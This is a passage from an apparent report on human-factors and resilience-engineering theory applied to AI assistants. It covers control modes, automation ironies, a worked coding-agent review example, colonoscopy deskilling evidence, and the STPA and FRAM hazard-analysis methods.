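| Strategic | Plenty | Predictions and long-term goals | The nurse expects two admissions at midnight and moves the sickest patient nearer the desk |
| Tactical | Enough | Plans, procedures and experience | The nurse does the rounds in order and follows the rules for calling a doctor |
| Opportunistic | Barely enough | Habit, or whatever stands out | The nurse goes to the loudest alarm |
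| Scrambled | Too little | Close to random | The nurse runs between beds and finishes nothing |

The model uses *subjectively* available time, the time people believe they have. This depends on how fast the process is moving, their competence, the support they get and the design of the equipment. Stanton and colleagues explain that the modes can reinforce themselves. If someone in scrambled control takes a wrong action, they end up further from the goal with less time left, and they panic more. A correct action brings them closer to the goal, so they seem to have more time and their control improves.

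People can also make more time for themselves. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026), Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues put airline crews in a Boeing 747 simulator and simulated a bird strike as they climbed away from an abandoned landing. One engine failed and two others surged until the crew reduced thrust. Some crews made time to run the procedures before returning to land. Another crew acted at once with little evaluation and turned towards the runway early, leaving too little time to finish the remaining work. The analysts judged that this crew had lapsed into scrambled control.

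The table seems better read as a list of modes than as a ranking. Hollnagel called strategic control the ideal in 1993, but Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson (2012), in *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, read the 2005 book as preferring no mode over another. The later view seems better because the right mode depends on the situation. A nurse whose patient has stopped breathing, for example, should respond immediately rather than plan for later in the shift.

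### Four layers at once

A nurse can adjust a drip carefully without knowing that the ward is about to run out of beds. A single control mode describes this situation poorly, so Hollnagel and Woods added the *Extended Control Model*, in which several layers of control loops run at the same time. On an airliner, the lowest layer, *tracking*, keeps the speed and heading at their set values from moment to moment. *Regulating* sets those values and carries out tasks such as a turn. *Monitoring* follows the progress of the flight and revises the route, and *targeting* chooses the goal, such as which airport to land at. Goals pass down through the layers and feedback passes up. Either pilots or automation can do the work of a layer. Hollnagel and Woods did not consider it essential to have exactly four layers.

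Woltjer and colleagues used the layers to study a second simulation, in an Airbus A330 that had just left Amsterdam. An engine began to overheat, lightning disabled some of the thrust controls, and bad weather was approaching the airport. Of the nine crews in the detailed analysis, four returned to Amsterdam and five landed in Brussels, one of them after two attempts at Amsterdam. In the five minutes after deciding to abandon the flight, actions made up 48% of the Amsterdam crews' activity, compared with 24% for the Brussels crews, who spent more of theirs planning. Some of the Amsterdam crews stayed focused on the engines and the descent and discussed where to land only when they were nearly there. They may have controlled the aeroplane well at the lower layers, but they had stopped considering whether Amsterdam was the right place to land.

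### Ironies of automation and automation surprise

Automation often takes over the lower layers, but this may not free people for the higher ones. Bainbridge explains why in her ironies of automation. By "irony" she means a solution that makes the problem bigger. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate her argument in *The ironies of 'human factors'*.

1. A designer considers the operator unreliable or expensive, and automates as much of the job as possible.
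2. The operator keeps the leftover tasks, often without much support, and has to check automation that the designer installed because it was supposed to do the job better than the operator.
3. To check it, and to take over when it fails, the operator has to know what good performance looks like. That takes skill, which people lose if they no longer do the work.
4. So the more advanced the automation, the more depends on the operator in the cases that are left.

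The argument assumes that the automation is incomplete and that a person is the backup. If a second program can do the checking, the second step is somewhat weaker, though somebody still has to deal with whatever both programs miss. The last step is about how much each remaining case matters, so the total harm can still fall if the automation fails rarely enough.

*Automation surprise* occurs when the machine does something its operator did not expect. The operator asks what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. In terms of the loop, the operator's understanding cannot explain an event because the machine acted on an input or a rule that the operator could not see. In the A330 simulation, the automatic thrust control engaged in some modes but not in others, a fault that no manual described. Hollnagel and Dekker describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a fatal case. Boeing had added software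 to smooth out the difference between the MAX and earlier 737s, and insisted that pilots switching to the new model needed no extra training. Neither the pilots nor the airlines knew the software existed. When the sensor failed, pilots who might have compensated had no way to recognise what was happening.

### An illustration: a developer and a coding agent

This example uses invented numbers. A developer is moving an online shop to a new payment service. A coding agent writes the changes separately, and the developer approves each one before it goes live. Reading a change properly takes ten minutes. One change in 20 has a serious fault. The developer catches four in five of these faults when reading properly but only one in five when skimming.

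From nine o'clock a change arrives every 15 minutes. The developer compares it with the plan, tests it, and has five minutes left to think about what comes next. This is tactical control, and all four layers are active. The developer follows individual lines of code, decides on each change, keeps track of the whole move and considers whether the shop should switch over today. A test of the agent alone on the same tasks would record one fault in 20 changes.

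At eleven the developer starts two more agents, and a change now arrives every five minutes, or 12 an hour. The developer can read six. By noon six changes are unread and review has become opportunistic, with the developer skimming and stopping only at a failed test or an alarming title. Skimming any single change is a reasonable trade-off, since 19 out of 20 are fine. A test of the agents alone would still show one fault in 20, with three times the output, which looks like an improvement.

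At half past twelve, one agent rewrites the code that runs when a payment request times out. The old payment service ignored repeated requests, but the new one charges the customer again. The developer read about this last week and would probably have noticed the problem with ten minutes of review. But the change is titled "Tidy error handling" and has passed every automatic check, so the developer approves it in 40 seconds. The checks use a simulated payment service that never times out. A test of the agent alone would also record a success if it used those checks, but if it included time-outs, it would reveal the fault and the company could fix it before any customer was affected.

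At one o'clock customers start to complain that the shop has charged them twice. The developer doesn't know which of two dozen changes is responsible, or why any agent would have touched the payment code. The agents are still building on the faulty change. The developer undoes the latest change, which has nothing to do with payments, and breaks the login page. Control is now close to scrambled. A test of the agent alone would not cover any of this, because the task ended when the code was finished. A separate test of repairs would probably start with a clear description of the bug, which the developer doesn't have.

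With careful review, $4 \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{5} = 0.04$ serious faults get through per hour, or one every 25 hours. If the developer skims everything, the rate rises to $12 \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{4}{5} = 0.48$ per hour, or about one every two hours. Output has tripled, but twelve times as many serious faults get through, even though the agents' own fault rate hasn't changed.

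If a better model made a serious fault in only one change in 200, the same calculation gives 0.048 serious faults an hour getting past a developer who skims, almost as few as with careful review of the weaker model. A company should want such a model if it can get one, and could identify it by testing the model alone. Unlike the pilots, who had to keep the aeroplane flying, the developer can also pause the agents at noon and read the six changes. Much of the time pressure in this example comes from the developer's choice to start two more agents, or from an employer who expects it.

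Hollnagel warns that when a machine takes over both detecting problems and correcting them, people lose track of what the system is doing and so lose control. An agent that runs its own checks and repairs its own failures does both. The developer sees the finished change and its passed checks, but not the failed attempts that might have prompted a closer look.

### How well the evidence supports the theory

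The example of the developer's gradual loss of control was built to fit the Contextual Control Model. Real behaviour is harder to classify, and someone has to decide which control mode a team is in.

Stanton and colleagues ran what they considered the first independent test of the model. They had 24 teams of four, most of them students, run the gas network for about an hour. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned a mode to each minute. A second researcher coded three of the 24 recordings, and their codes correlated at 0.79. The model predicted that teams would normally move one step at a time, for example from tactical to opportunistic rather than straight to scrambled. All but five of the 280 changes of mode were single steps. Teams sharing a room spent more time in tactical control than one of the two groups of separated teams.

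This is decent evidence that trained observers can use the categories in a similar way, although three tapes is a small sample and correlation is not the same as agreement. The finding about single steps is weaker than it looks, because almost any gradually changing quantity, such as temperature, will mostly move between neighbouring bands if you divide it into four.

Lindbom and colleagues tried to make the coding less dependent on the observer's impression. They watched two groups of Swedish fire officers handle simulated emergencies and scored each five-minute interval on four observable signs, such as whether the group was looking for information. They combined these scores with nine questionnaire items that the group answered afterwards, and assigned each interval the mode with the highest total. One group was clearly opportunistic in one interval and scrambled in the next, where scrambled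 scored 0.56 and tactical 0.45. The questionnaire answers were the same for both intervals, but in the second the observers saw no search for information and could not tell whether the group was comparing alternatives. They acknowledge that the evaluator constructs the mode, and they leave open whether it is connected to results such as completing the mission.

Woltjer and colleagues compared crews' control modes with airline experts' ratings of whether the crews had taken the desirable actions. Crews in higher modes generally scored better, but in handling the damaged engines, crews classed as opportunistic, tactical and mainly strategic all scored 57%. The two measures also overlap. In the Amsterdam simulation, the experts' six-item checklist for anticipation included collecting weather reports from nearby airports, discussing the weather before diverting, and not landing at Amsterdam.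 A crew that plans ahead will do well on such a list almost by definition. Woltjer and colleagues did not test the match between modes and ratings statistically, and they call the extended model "a descriptive method".

A predictive theory would need to identify the control mode from something other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. Hollnagel attempted this in 1998 with CREAM, a method that estimated the control mode and the chance of error from working conditions. He has since called it obsolete. In *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues gave 16 students between 3 and 18 minutes to repair a disrupted flight schedule. Students with more time generally reported a higher mode, though the relationship was not linear, and the timing of their mouse clicks did not indicate which mode they were in. Some of the poor results came from students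 who reported tactical control with only three minutes to work, and who may have started plans they had no time to finish.

Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich (2026) tested this kind of mismatch more directly. They had 37 people play an air traffic control game over three sessions at four levels of difficulty. People planned more when they felt they had mental capacity to spare. Planning was associated with better scores on complex tasks when people had that capacity, and with worse scores when they planned despite feeling short of it. The game recorded the scores, which avoids the overlap in the cockpit study, but questionnaires still measured the modes and the sense of capacity. Hollnagel published the model 33 years earlier, and Kim and colleagues write that empirical validation of its mechanisms "remains limited".

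The criticism that the modes describe more than they predict is therefore mostly fair. They help an analyst decide what to look at, such as how much time people think they have and whether anyone is still thinking about the goal, but they are not suitable for forecasting an error rate. Code review would be a good place to test whether they can predict more. A company already records when each change arrives and when the developer approves it, so it could predict when review will become opportunistic, plant harmless faults, and see whether the developer starts to miss them at that point.

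## Resilience, and what AI assistance can do to it

The developer who fell behind on code review still had a reserve, because pausing the agents would have given an hour to catch up. Resilience engineering studies where such reserves come from, what uses them up, and why managers often learn too late that they are gone. *Resilience* is the ability of a system to keep working, or to recover, when events go beyond what people prepared it for. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* adds that the system can adjust before, during or after the disturbance. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) argues that resilience is what a system can do next rather than something it has, so a ward that got through last winter may not get through this one.

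### Four meanings of one word

Engineers use "resilience" for several different things, which Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, sorts into four groups.

*Rebound* is the return to normal after a shock, as when a ward loses its computers at midnight and resumes its usual routine by six. *Robustness* is the ability to absorb a wider range of disturbances, usually planned-for ones, such as a power cut that the backup batteries can cover. *Graceful extensibility* is the ability to extend what the system can do when a surprise pushes it past its limits. After a bus crash, for example, an emergency department might postpone operations, call in staff from home and treat people in the outpatient clinic. *Sustained adaptability* is the ability to keep finding new ways to do this for years, as staff, patients and equipment change.

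The opposite of graceful extensibility is *brittleness*, a sudden collapse of performance when events exceed the system's limits. A system can be both robust and brittle. Batteries that last four hours make a ward robust to a three-hour power cut, but if the cut lasts into a fifth hour, every monitor shuts off.

AI researchers use "robustness" more narrowly. They give a model unusual inputs, such as blurred scans, misspelt notes or deliberately misleading prompts, and check whether its answers are still right. This is close to Woods's robustness, except that the unit of analysis is the model alone. Such tests might show that a risk score stays accurate when blood pressures are missing, but they don't show whether the ward using it can cope with two nurses off sick.

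The other three senses of resilience are further from what such a test measures. Rebound begins after the wrong answer and depends on how soon somebody notices that the scores have been wrong since midnight and goes back to the patients. Graceful extensibility requires switching to a different way of doing the work, which a fixed formula cannot do. An AI agent that stops and asks for help when its approach fails can do this, and its developer can test for that without a user. Sustained adaptability usually has to continue after any single model is replaced, so it has to come from the hospital.

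### Hollnagel's four potentials

Hollnagel divides resilience by what a system has to be able to do. *Resilience times four* (2015), a review of a book he co-edited, lists responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning. A team that uses an AI assistant could ask itself questions like these:

| Potential | A ward with a risk score | A software team with coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | If the score goes offline at 2 a.m., whom do the nurses examine first? | Who can undo a faulty change without an agent's help? |
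| Monitor | Would anyone notice that the score had become less accurate since the ward bought new monitors? | Does anyone track how long reviewers spend on each change? |
| Learn | When a patient gets worse without an alert, does the committee that sets the threshold hear about it? | When a reviewer rewrites an agent's work, do the other reviewers find out why? |
| Anticipate | What will the ward do next winter if it has scheduled fewer rounds because of the score? | What will the team do when the supplier retires the model? |

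Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, use "resilience" more broadly than this report does, to include how individuals handle stress, but two of their warnings apply here. A fallback procedure has to work when time is short and the person best able to help is busy. A team can also look well coordinated and still be fragile if every difficult case goes to the same specialist.

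### Graceful extensibility and saturation

Woods later developed a theory of graceful extensibility, which assumes that resources are always limited and that the world keeps changing. Every unit, whether a nurse, a ward or a hospital, can therefore handle only a limited range of events, and eventually something will happen outside that range.

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) uses *saturation* to mean the point at which current demands have used up a unit's capacity to respond. Woods calls the capacity left before that point the unit's *capacity for manoeuvre*. The *risk of saturation* compares this with what present and coming demands will require. No unit can keep enough in reserve for every surprise, so a unit near its limit depends on neighbouring units for extra capacity.

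An invented example shows how an AI assistant can affect this. One experienced nurse answers deterioration alerts for three wards at night. On an ordinary night there are four alerts an hour and each takes ten minutes, which fills 40 minutes of every hour. On a bad night there are seven, or 70 minutes of work, and the queue grows by one patient an hour. If a colleague in intensive care can spare 15 minutes an hour, the two of them have 75 minutes between them and can keep up. In general, the queue keeps growing if

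$$\lambda m > 60 + h$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of alerts an hour, $m$ is the minutes each one takes, and $h$ is the minutes an hour that neighbours lend.

The hospital then buys an AI assistant that pulls together each patient's history and recent readings, and the time per alert falls to six minutes. On a bad night, alerts now take up only 42 minutes of each hour. If nothing else changes, the assistant has made the nurse much harder to saturate. But a manager notices that on ordinary nights the nurse is busy for only 24 minutes an hour, and gives the nurse three more wards.

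| Situation | Alerts an hour | Minutes each | Work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wards, ordinary night, no assistant | 4 | 10 | 40 minutes |
| Three wards, bad night, no assistant | 7 | 10 | 70 minutes |
| Six wards, ordinary night, assistant working | 8 | 6 | 48 minutes |
| Six wards, ordinary night, assistant offline | 8 | 10 | 80 minutes |

On ordinary nights the patients would barely notice. Under the simplest assumptions of queueing theory, in which alerts arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average wait before the nurse gets to a patient is

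$$W = \frac{m\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lambda m}{60}$$

This gives 20 minutes with three wards and no assistant, and 24 minutes with six wards and the assistant. When the assistant goes offline, an ordinary night becomes worse than a bad night used to be. Even with the colleague's help, the queue grows by one patient every two hours. If the nurse is also out of practice at piecing together a history and now needs 12 minutes, the queue grows by nearly two patients an hour. A test of the assistant's summaries would give the same result regardless of how many wards the nurse covers.

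Hollnagel quotes a "law of stretched systems", which he credits to Lawrence Hirschhorn: whenever someone improves a system, people use the improvement to work faster or do more. This isn't inevitable, since the manager could have left the nurse with three wards. But unused time looks like waste on a quiet night, and the hospital may have bought the assistant on the grounds that it would save staff time.

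The Dutch and Belgian railways gave up a reserve in a similar way. In December 2012 they launched the Fyra, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels, and withdrew the older service on the route. They took the Fyra out of service less than six weeks later, after a series of breakdowns that ended with a train losing a base plate because of ice. The older service was no longer running, so passengers could not go back to it.

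Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge realise, partly because staff quietly make up for the weaknesses. If the night nurse always manages somehow, the manager has no reason to suspect that six wards are too many. Woods identifies three ways in which the ability to stretch breaks down:

- *Decompensation* is running out of responses while problems keep arriving, as the nurse does when the assistant is offline.
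- *Working at cross-purposes* occurs when each group does what is sensible for itself and makes things worse overall. Intensive care might stop lending its nurse in order to protect its own patients.
- *Getting stuck in outdated approaches* means keeping a plan after the evidence has turned against it. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, before which managers under pressure to keep to schedule had discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

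Stretching also takes skill, particularly when the trouble is new. *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a post on the software operations blog Surfing Complexity, points out that in a completely novel failure, operators have to work out what to do on the spot and then change the running system themselves. They can only do that if they understand the system, which is harder if they have mostly been approving an agent's repairs.

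### Safety-I, Safety-II and two versions of work

If staff routinely make up for a system's weaknesses, an organisation that studies only its accidents will learn little about how they do it. Hollnagel calls the usual approach to safety *Safety-I*. It defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong, so people investigate failures and try to remove the causes. *Safety-II* defines safety as having as many things as possible go right, so people study ordinary work as well.

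Hollnagel's reason for studying ordinary work comes from the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off. The same shortcuts that usually let people get the work done occasionally contribute to a failure.

Suppose the nurses on a ward shorten the routine checks on 1,000 stable patients a month to spend more time with the unstable ones, and two of the 1,000 come to harm. An investigator who looks only at those two cases will find a shortened check in both and may recommend banning the practice. Whether a ban is wise depends on how many unstable patients the extra time saved, which incident reports don't record.

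A closely related distinction is between *work-as-imagined*, how designers and rule-writers suppose people do a job, and *work-as-done*, how people actually do it. Hollnagel's examples of work-as-imagined include an official promise that clear, unambiguous wording on the radio would make runways safer. The controllers who shorten their standard messages to keep up with traffic are an example of work-as-done.

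AI assistants create new imagined work, because their safety often depends on a person checking the output. A hospital's policy may say that a doctor compares every AI-drafted discharge letter with the patient's notes. If that takes five minutes and there are 30 letters, the policy requires two and a half hours. A doctor who has 45 minutes can spend only 90 seconds on each letter, so a safety argument that assumes five-minute checks doesn't apply to this hospital.

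A trial with real users can also mislead if conditions are too easy. Hollnagel quotes a 1959 warning by the engineering psychologists Taylor and Garvey that training can hide the difference between a good design and a poor one, and that the difference may reappear when operators are under stress. A hospital that tests two assistants on a quiet afternoon with well-trained volunteers could find them equally good and choose the one that fails when the hospital is busy in winter.

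### Does assistance wear away the skill behind it?

The example of the night nurse assumed that she would need 12 minutes instead of ten. Bainbridge's ironies of automation predict some loss of skill, but experiments are needed to find out how much skill people lose and how fast. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

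Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed a program to mark suspected growths on the screen. From late 2021, the date of the appointment determined whether the program was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the program arrived, leaving out the first 100 at each centre to give the doctors time to get used to the program. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

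Before the centres introduced the program, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, with the program off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

The apparent loss of skill may have other explanations, partly because the two groups of patients were not the same. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres gave the free appointments to people on the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study's categories, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they could only partly adjust for differences between the groups. They also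 had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which makes it hard to tell a loss of skill from haste. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, which would be expected if its rate in the first three months had been high by chance.

The result for examinations *with* AI is harder to explain as a loss of skill. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the program on, which is better than the 22.4% with it off but no better than the 28.4% before they had the program. Either their own detection fell so far that the AI only partly made up for it, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that the same decline may have inflated the benefit of AI in earlier trials by lowering the performance of doctors in the comparison groups. The second explanation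 seems at least as likely, given what happened to the waiting list.

The choice between these explanations matters for whether a hospital should use the program. Say that AI changes detection by $g$ percentage points when it is on, that using it costs doctors $d$ points when it is off, and that it is off for a share $p$ of examinations. Average detection rises if

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,d$$

Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI added 8.1 points. With $g = 8.1$ and $d = 6$, the hospital benefits overall unless the program is off more than 57% of the time. But if the Polish before-and-after figures reflect only the effect of AI, $g$ is $25.3 - 28.4 = -3.1$, and the hospital is worse off whether the program is on or off.

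Later studies have not confirmed the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the last rate was no better than the first. In both groups, the odds of finding such a polyp after AI was removed were compatible with a modest decline from the period before AI, but not with one as large as in Poland.

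Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days. The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the additional growths they missed were probably less serious. If many of those were smaller than 5 mm, a similar decline would not have shown up in the Norwegian measure.

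*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at it improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but notes that the research team included developers of the system. It also wrongly attributes the Polish decline mainly to less experienced doctors, when the Polish study included none. Doctors in the Japanese study may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a small loss of skill.

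*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, suggests that the program may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Doctors working without AI found more large adenomas, and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The study was not randomised, so the patients with cancer may have ended up in the rooms without AI for some other reason. The overall detection rate cannot show whether AI draws attention away from dangerous growths, because it counts a 3 mm growth and a cancer equally. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

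The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, at least among doctors who use AI for months rather than decades. A temporary drop while doctors alternate between working with and without AI is more plausible. Three of the study's authors, replying to letters about it, described their work as generating a hypothesis and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) question whether "deskilling" is the right word and prefer "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as making sure the camera has covered the whole bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it will need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend auditing performance with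 and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. For the night nurse, that might mean working one shift a month without the assistant, even if the work is somewhat slower.

AI assistance can also increase a team's reserve capacity. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support workers, who resolved 15% more problems an hour on average with an AI assistant. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. Such a team has more people who can take over when a colleague is overloaded, as long as the assistant is working.

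### The case against resilience engineering

Some of the strongest objections to these ideas come from within safety science. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, edited the first book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that Hollnagel's Safety-I, in which engineers wait for accidents and then look for someone to blame, is a caricature. Engineers who build aircraft and missiles have for decades looked for hazards before anything goes wrong and tried to design them out. She also objects to defining safety by how much goes right, because a system can succeed nearly every day while a serious hazard remains. Her alternative, Safety-III, is to identify the losses that people find unacceptable and design the whole system, including its management, to control the hazards that could cause those losses.

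Dominic Cooper, a psychologist who specialises in workplace safety, argues in *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022) that Safety-II's central terms are too vague to test and that its supporters have produced very little evidence that it reduces injuries.

Hollnagel answers the charge of caricature by saying that Safety-II is meant to complement Safety-I, and that organisations need both. That is sensible, but it doesn't address Leveson's historical point, which seems to be right. The Safety-I label fits some incident reviews, such as one that blames a nurse for missing an alert and ignores the false alarms, but it describes hazard analysis in aviation poorly. The two sides are also closer on AI than the argument suggests. Leveson would treat a night nurse's exhaustion as a failure to control a hazard and Woods would call it saturation, but both would investigate who added the extra wards.

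Woods has tried to make the terms less vague by defining brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. This definition helps when analysts can count demand and capacity, such as the number of alerts and the minutes available to handle them. It helps much less when the reserve is a team's ability to improvise, which nobody can measure in advance. Analysts also risk circular reasoning if they call a hospital resilient because it coped and then explain that it coped because it was resilient.

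The most serious objection is the lack of evidence about outcomes. Woods says the key evidence comes from comparing cases where people managed to stretch with cases where they failed. Researchers usually choose such cases knowing how they ended, which makes it easy to find the expected pattern. Supporters can fairly reply that serious accidents are too rare for a quick test. A hospital that halved its preventable deaths from five a year would need about nine years of records before the change and nine after to have a good chance of showing the drop statistically.

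But researchers can study resilience without waiting for deaths. The colonoscopy studies each measured something that happens every day, and together they have already cast doubt on a plausible claim about AI and skill. A hospital could similarly record how long the night nurse takes to handle an alert with and without the assistant, or raise the number of alerts in a simulation until the queue starts to grow, which is roughly the idea behind a Resilience Stress Test. If teams that score well on such measures do no better in the next real outage, Cooper will have a much stronger case.

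## Finding hazards in the interaction

A hospital deciding whether to install an AI assistant needs a list of what could go wrong, because it can't wait years to see how well its staff cope. Engineers have made such lists since the 1940s, mostly by looking for parts that might break. Lists made that way tend to leave out what happens between the machine and the person using it.

### When every part works

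In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team lists how each component of a system could fail, why, and what would happen next. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which analysts score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability. The product of the scores, between 1 and 125, helps them decide what to fix first. In a *fault tree*, the analyst works backward from an unwanted event, asking what could cause it and then what could cause each cause, and joins the causes with AND and OR.

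On the ward with the risk score, a deteriorating patient goes unnoticed if both the score and the nurse miss the patient. The score missed 10% of these patients, and nurses working without it missed 15%. A simple fault tree multiplies the two rates to get 1.5%, which is valid only if the misses are independent. They were not independent on this ward, because nurses had stopped looking hard at patients without a flag. An analyst can build this dependence into a fault tree, but only after suspecting that it exists.

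Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that the older methods rely on such assumptions throughout, and they collect accidents in which nothing broke. One is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The lander was descending on its engines, and its software had to shut them down as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The legs shook the sensors as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody put it in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. It registered the shaking as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface. (The lander sent back no data on the way down, so this is the likeliest explanation rather than a certain one.)

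The legs, sensors, software and engines all met their specifications. An FMEA would cover a broken sensor, but it would have no obvious row for a working sensor that correctly reports a shake. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) instead traces the loss around a control loop, in which the touchdown signal led the software to treat the craft as landed and command the engines to stop.

A person can also hold the mistaken belief. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that touched down very softly in a crosswind at Moscow in 2012. The switches that sense weight on the wheels did not register the landing, so the software kept the thrust reversers from deploying, as it was designed to do in flight. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed and applied high engine power to stop faster. The aircraft sped up and hit an embankment.

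### STPA: looking for unsafe commands

Leveson's alternative is *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which treats an accident as a loss of control. The analyst looks for commands that would be unsafe, then works out why someone or something might give them. Hollnagel and Woods also focus on control, but STPA has a more definite procedure. An invented case can illustrate it.

In an emergency department, a triage nurse decides how long each new patient can safely wait. A receptionist types in the complaint and a junior nurse takes the pulse, blood pressure and temperature. An AI assistant reads all this and suggests a category from 1 (see immediately) to 5 (can wait for hours). The triage nurse accepts or changes the suggestion, and the doctors call patients in the resulting order.

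The analyst first decides which *losses* are unacceptable. Here the loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm because treatment came too late. The analyst then names the hazards that could lead to it, in this case that an urgent patient waits longer than is safe. Leveson and Thomas warn against writing "the assistant fails" at this stage, because naming one component makes it easy to overlook other causes. Finally, the analyst restates the hazard as a safety constraint, that no urgent patient may wait longer than is safe.

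In the second step, the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls, commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The hospital's triage committee configures the assistant and writes the policy. The nurse sets the categories, which determine the order of the queue. Each controller acts on a *process model*, its beliefs about whatever it controls. Drawing the diagram can reveal missing feedback. Here, no feedback runs from the waiting room to the assistant, so its rating stays the same until somebody enters new readings. The committee hears from the department only when someone files an incident report.

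An analyst might wonder whether to classify the assistant's suggestion as a command to the nurse or as feedback about the patient. Leveson and Thomas think such choices rarely matter much, because a problem the analyst misses in one form will turn up later in the other.

The third step is to find *unsafe control actions*. A command is unsafe only in some context, and there are four ways it can be:

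| Type | In the emergency department |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The nurse leaves a patient with sepsis in category 4 |
| Giving it | The nurse marks a patient who could wait as urgent when only one bed is left and a sicker patient needs it |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse waits 30 minutes for the assistant's suggestion before marking an obviously ill patient as urgent |
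| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The nurse stops checking a waiting patient before a doctor has seen them |

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but that applies only to commands already on the diagram. The analyst may still have left out a command that matters.

Finally, the analyst writes *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could come about or how a safe one could still fail. Practitioners found this hard. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure to help newcomers who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps. It divides the explanations into four classes. For the patient with sepsis they might be:

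1. The nurse has the right information and still leaves the patient in category 4, because changing a suggestion needs a senior colleague's approval and six people are waiting.
2. The nurse has old information. The assistant suggested category 4 at nine o'clock, and at ten the screen still shows 4, although the patient is now confused.
3. The nurse makes the right change, but the doctors work from a separate list that doesn't update until the nurse closes the record.
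4. The change reaches the doctors, but every bed is full.

Each scenario suggests a remedy. For the second, the screen could show how old the readings are and prompt the nurse to repeat them after half an hour. A more accurate assessment by the assistant at nine o'clock would not help this patient, because category 4 may have been correct at the time.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including a Dutch tool that warns of sepsis in premature babies before clinicians suspect it. They found that STPA's steps could be applied to AI, though analysts had to adapt them for systems that are opaque, act autonomously or produce complex output.

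### FRAM: ordinary work that combines badly

An analyst using Hollnagel's *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) starts by assuming that everyone is doing the job more or less acceptably, then looks for ways ordinary variation could combine to cause harm. *Where the rubber meets the road* (Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel, 2015) explains how to build a FRAM model from interviews, observation or written procedures.

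The analyst first lists *functions*, which are activities rather than parts. For the emergency department they include recording the complaint, taking readings, suggesting a category, setting a category, re-checking people who are waiting, and treating them. The analyst then describes each function by up to six aspects. For setting a category, they could be:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
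| Input | What starts the function, or what it changes | The patient reaches the triage desk |
| Output | The result | A category from 1 to 5 |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | Readings are in the record |
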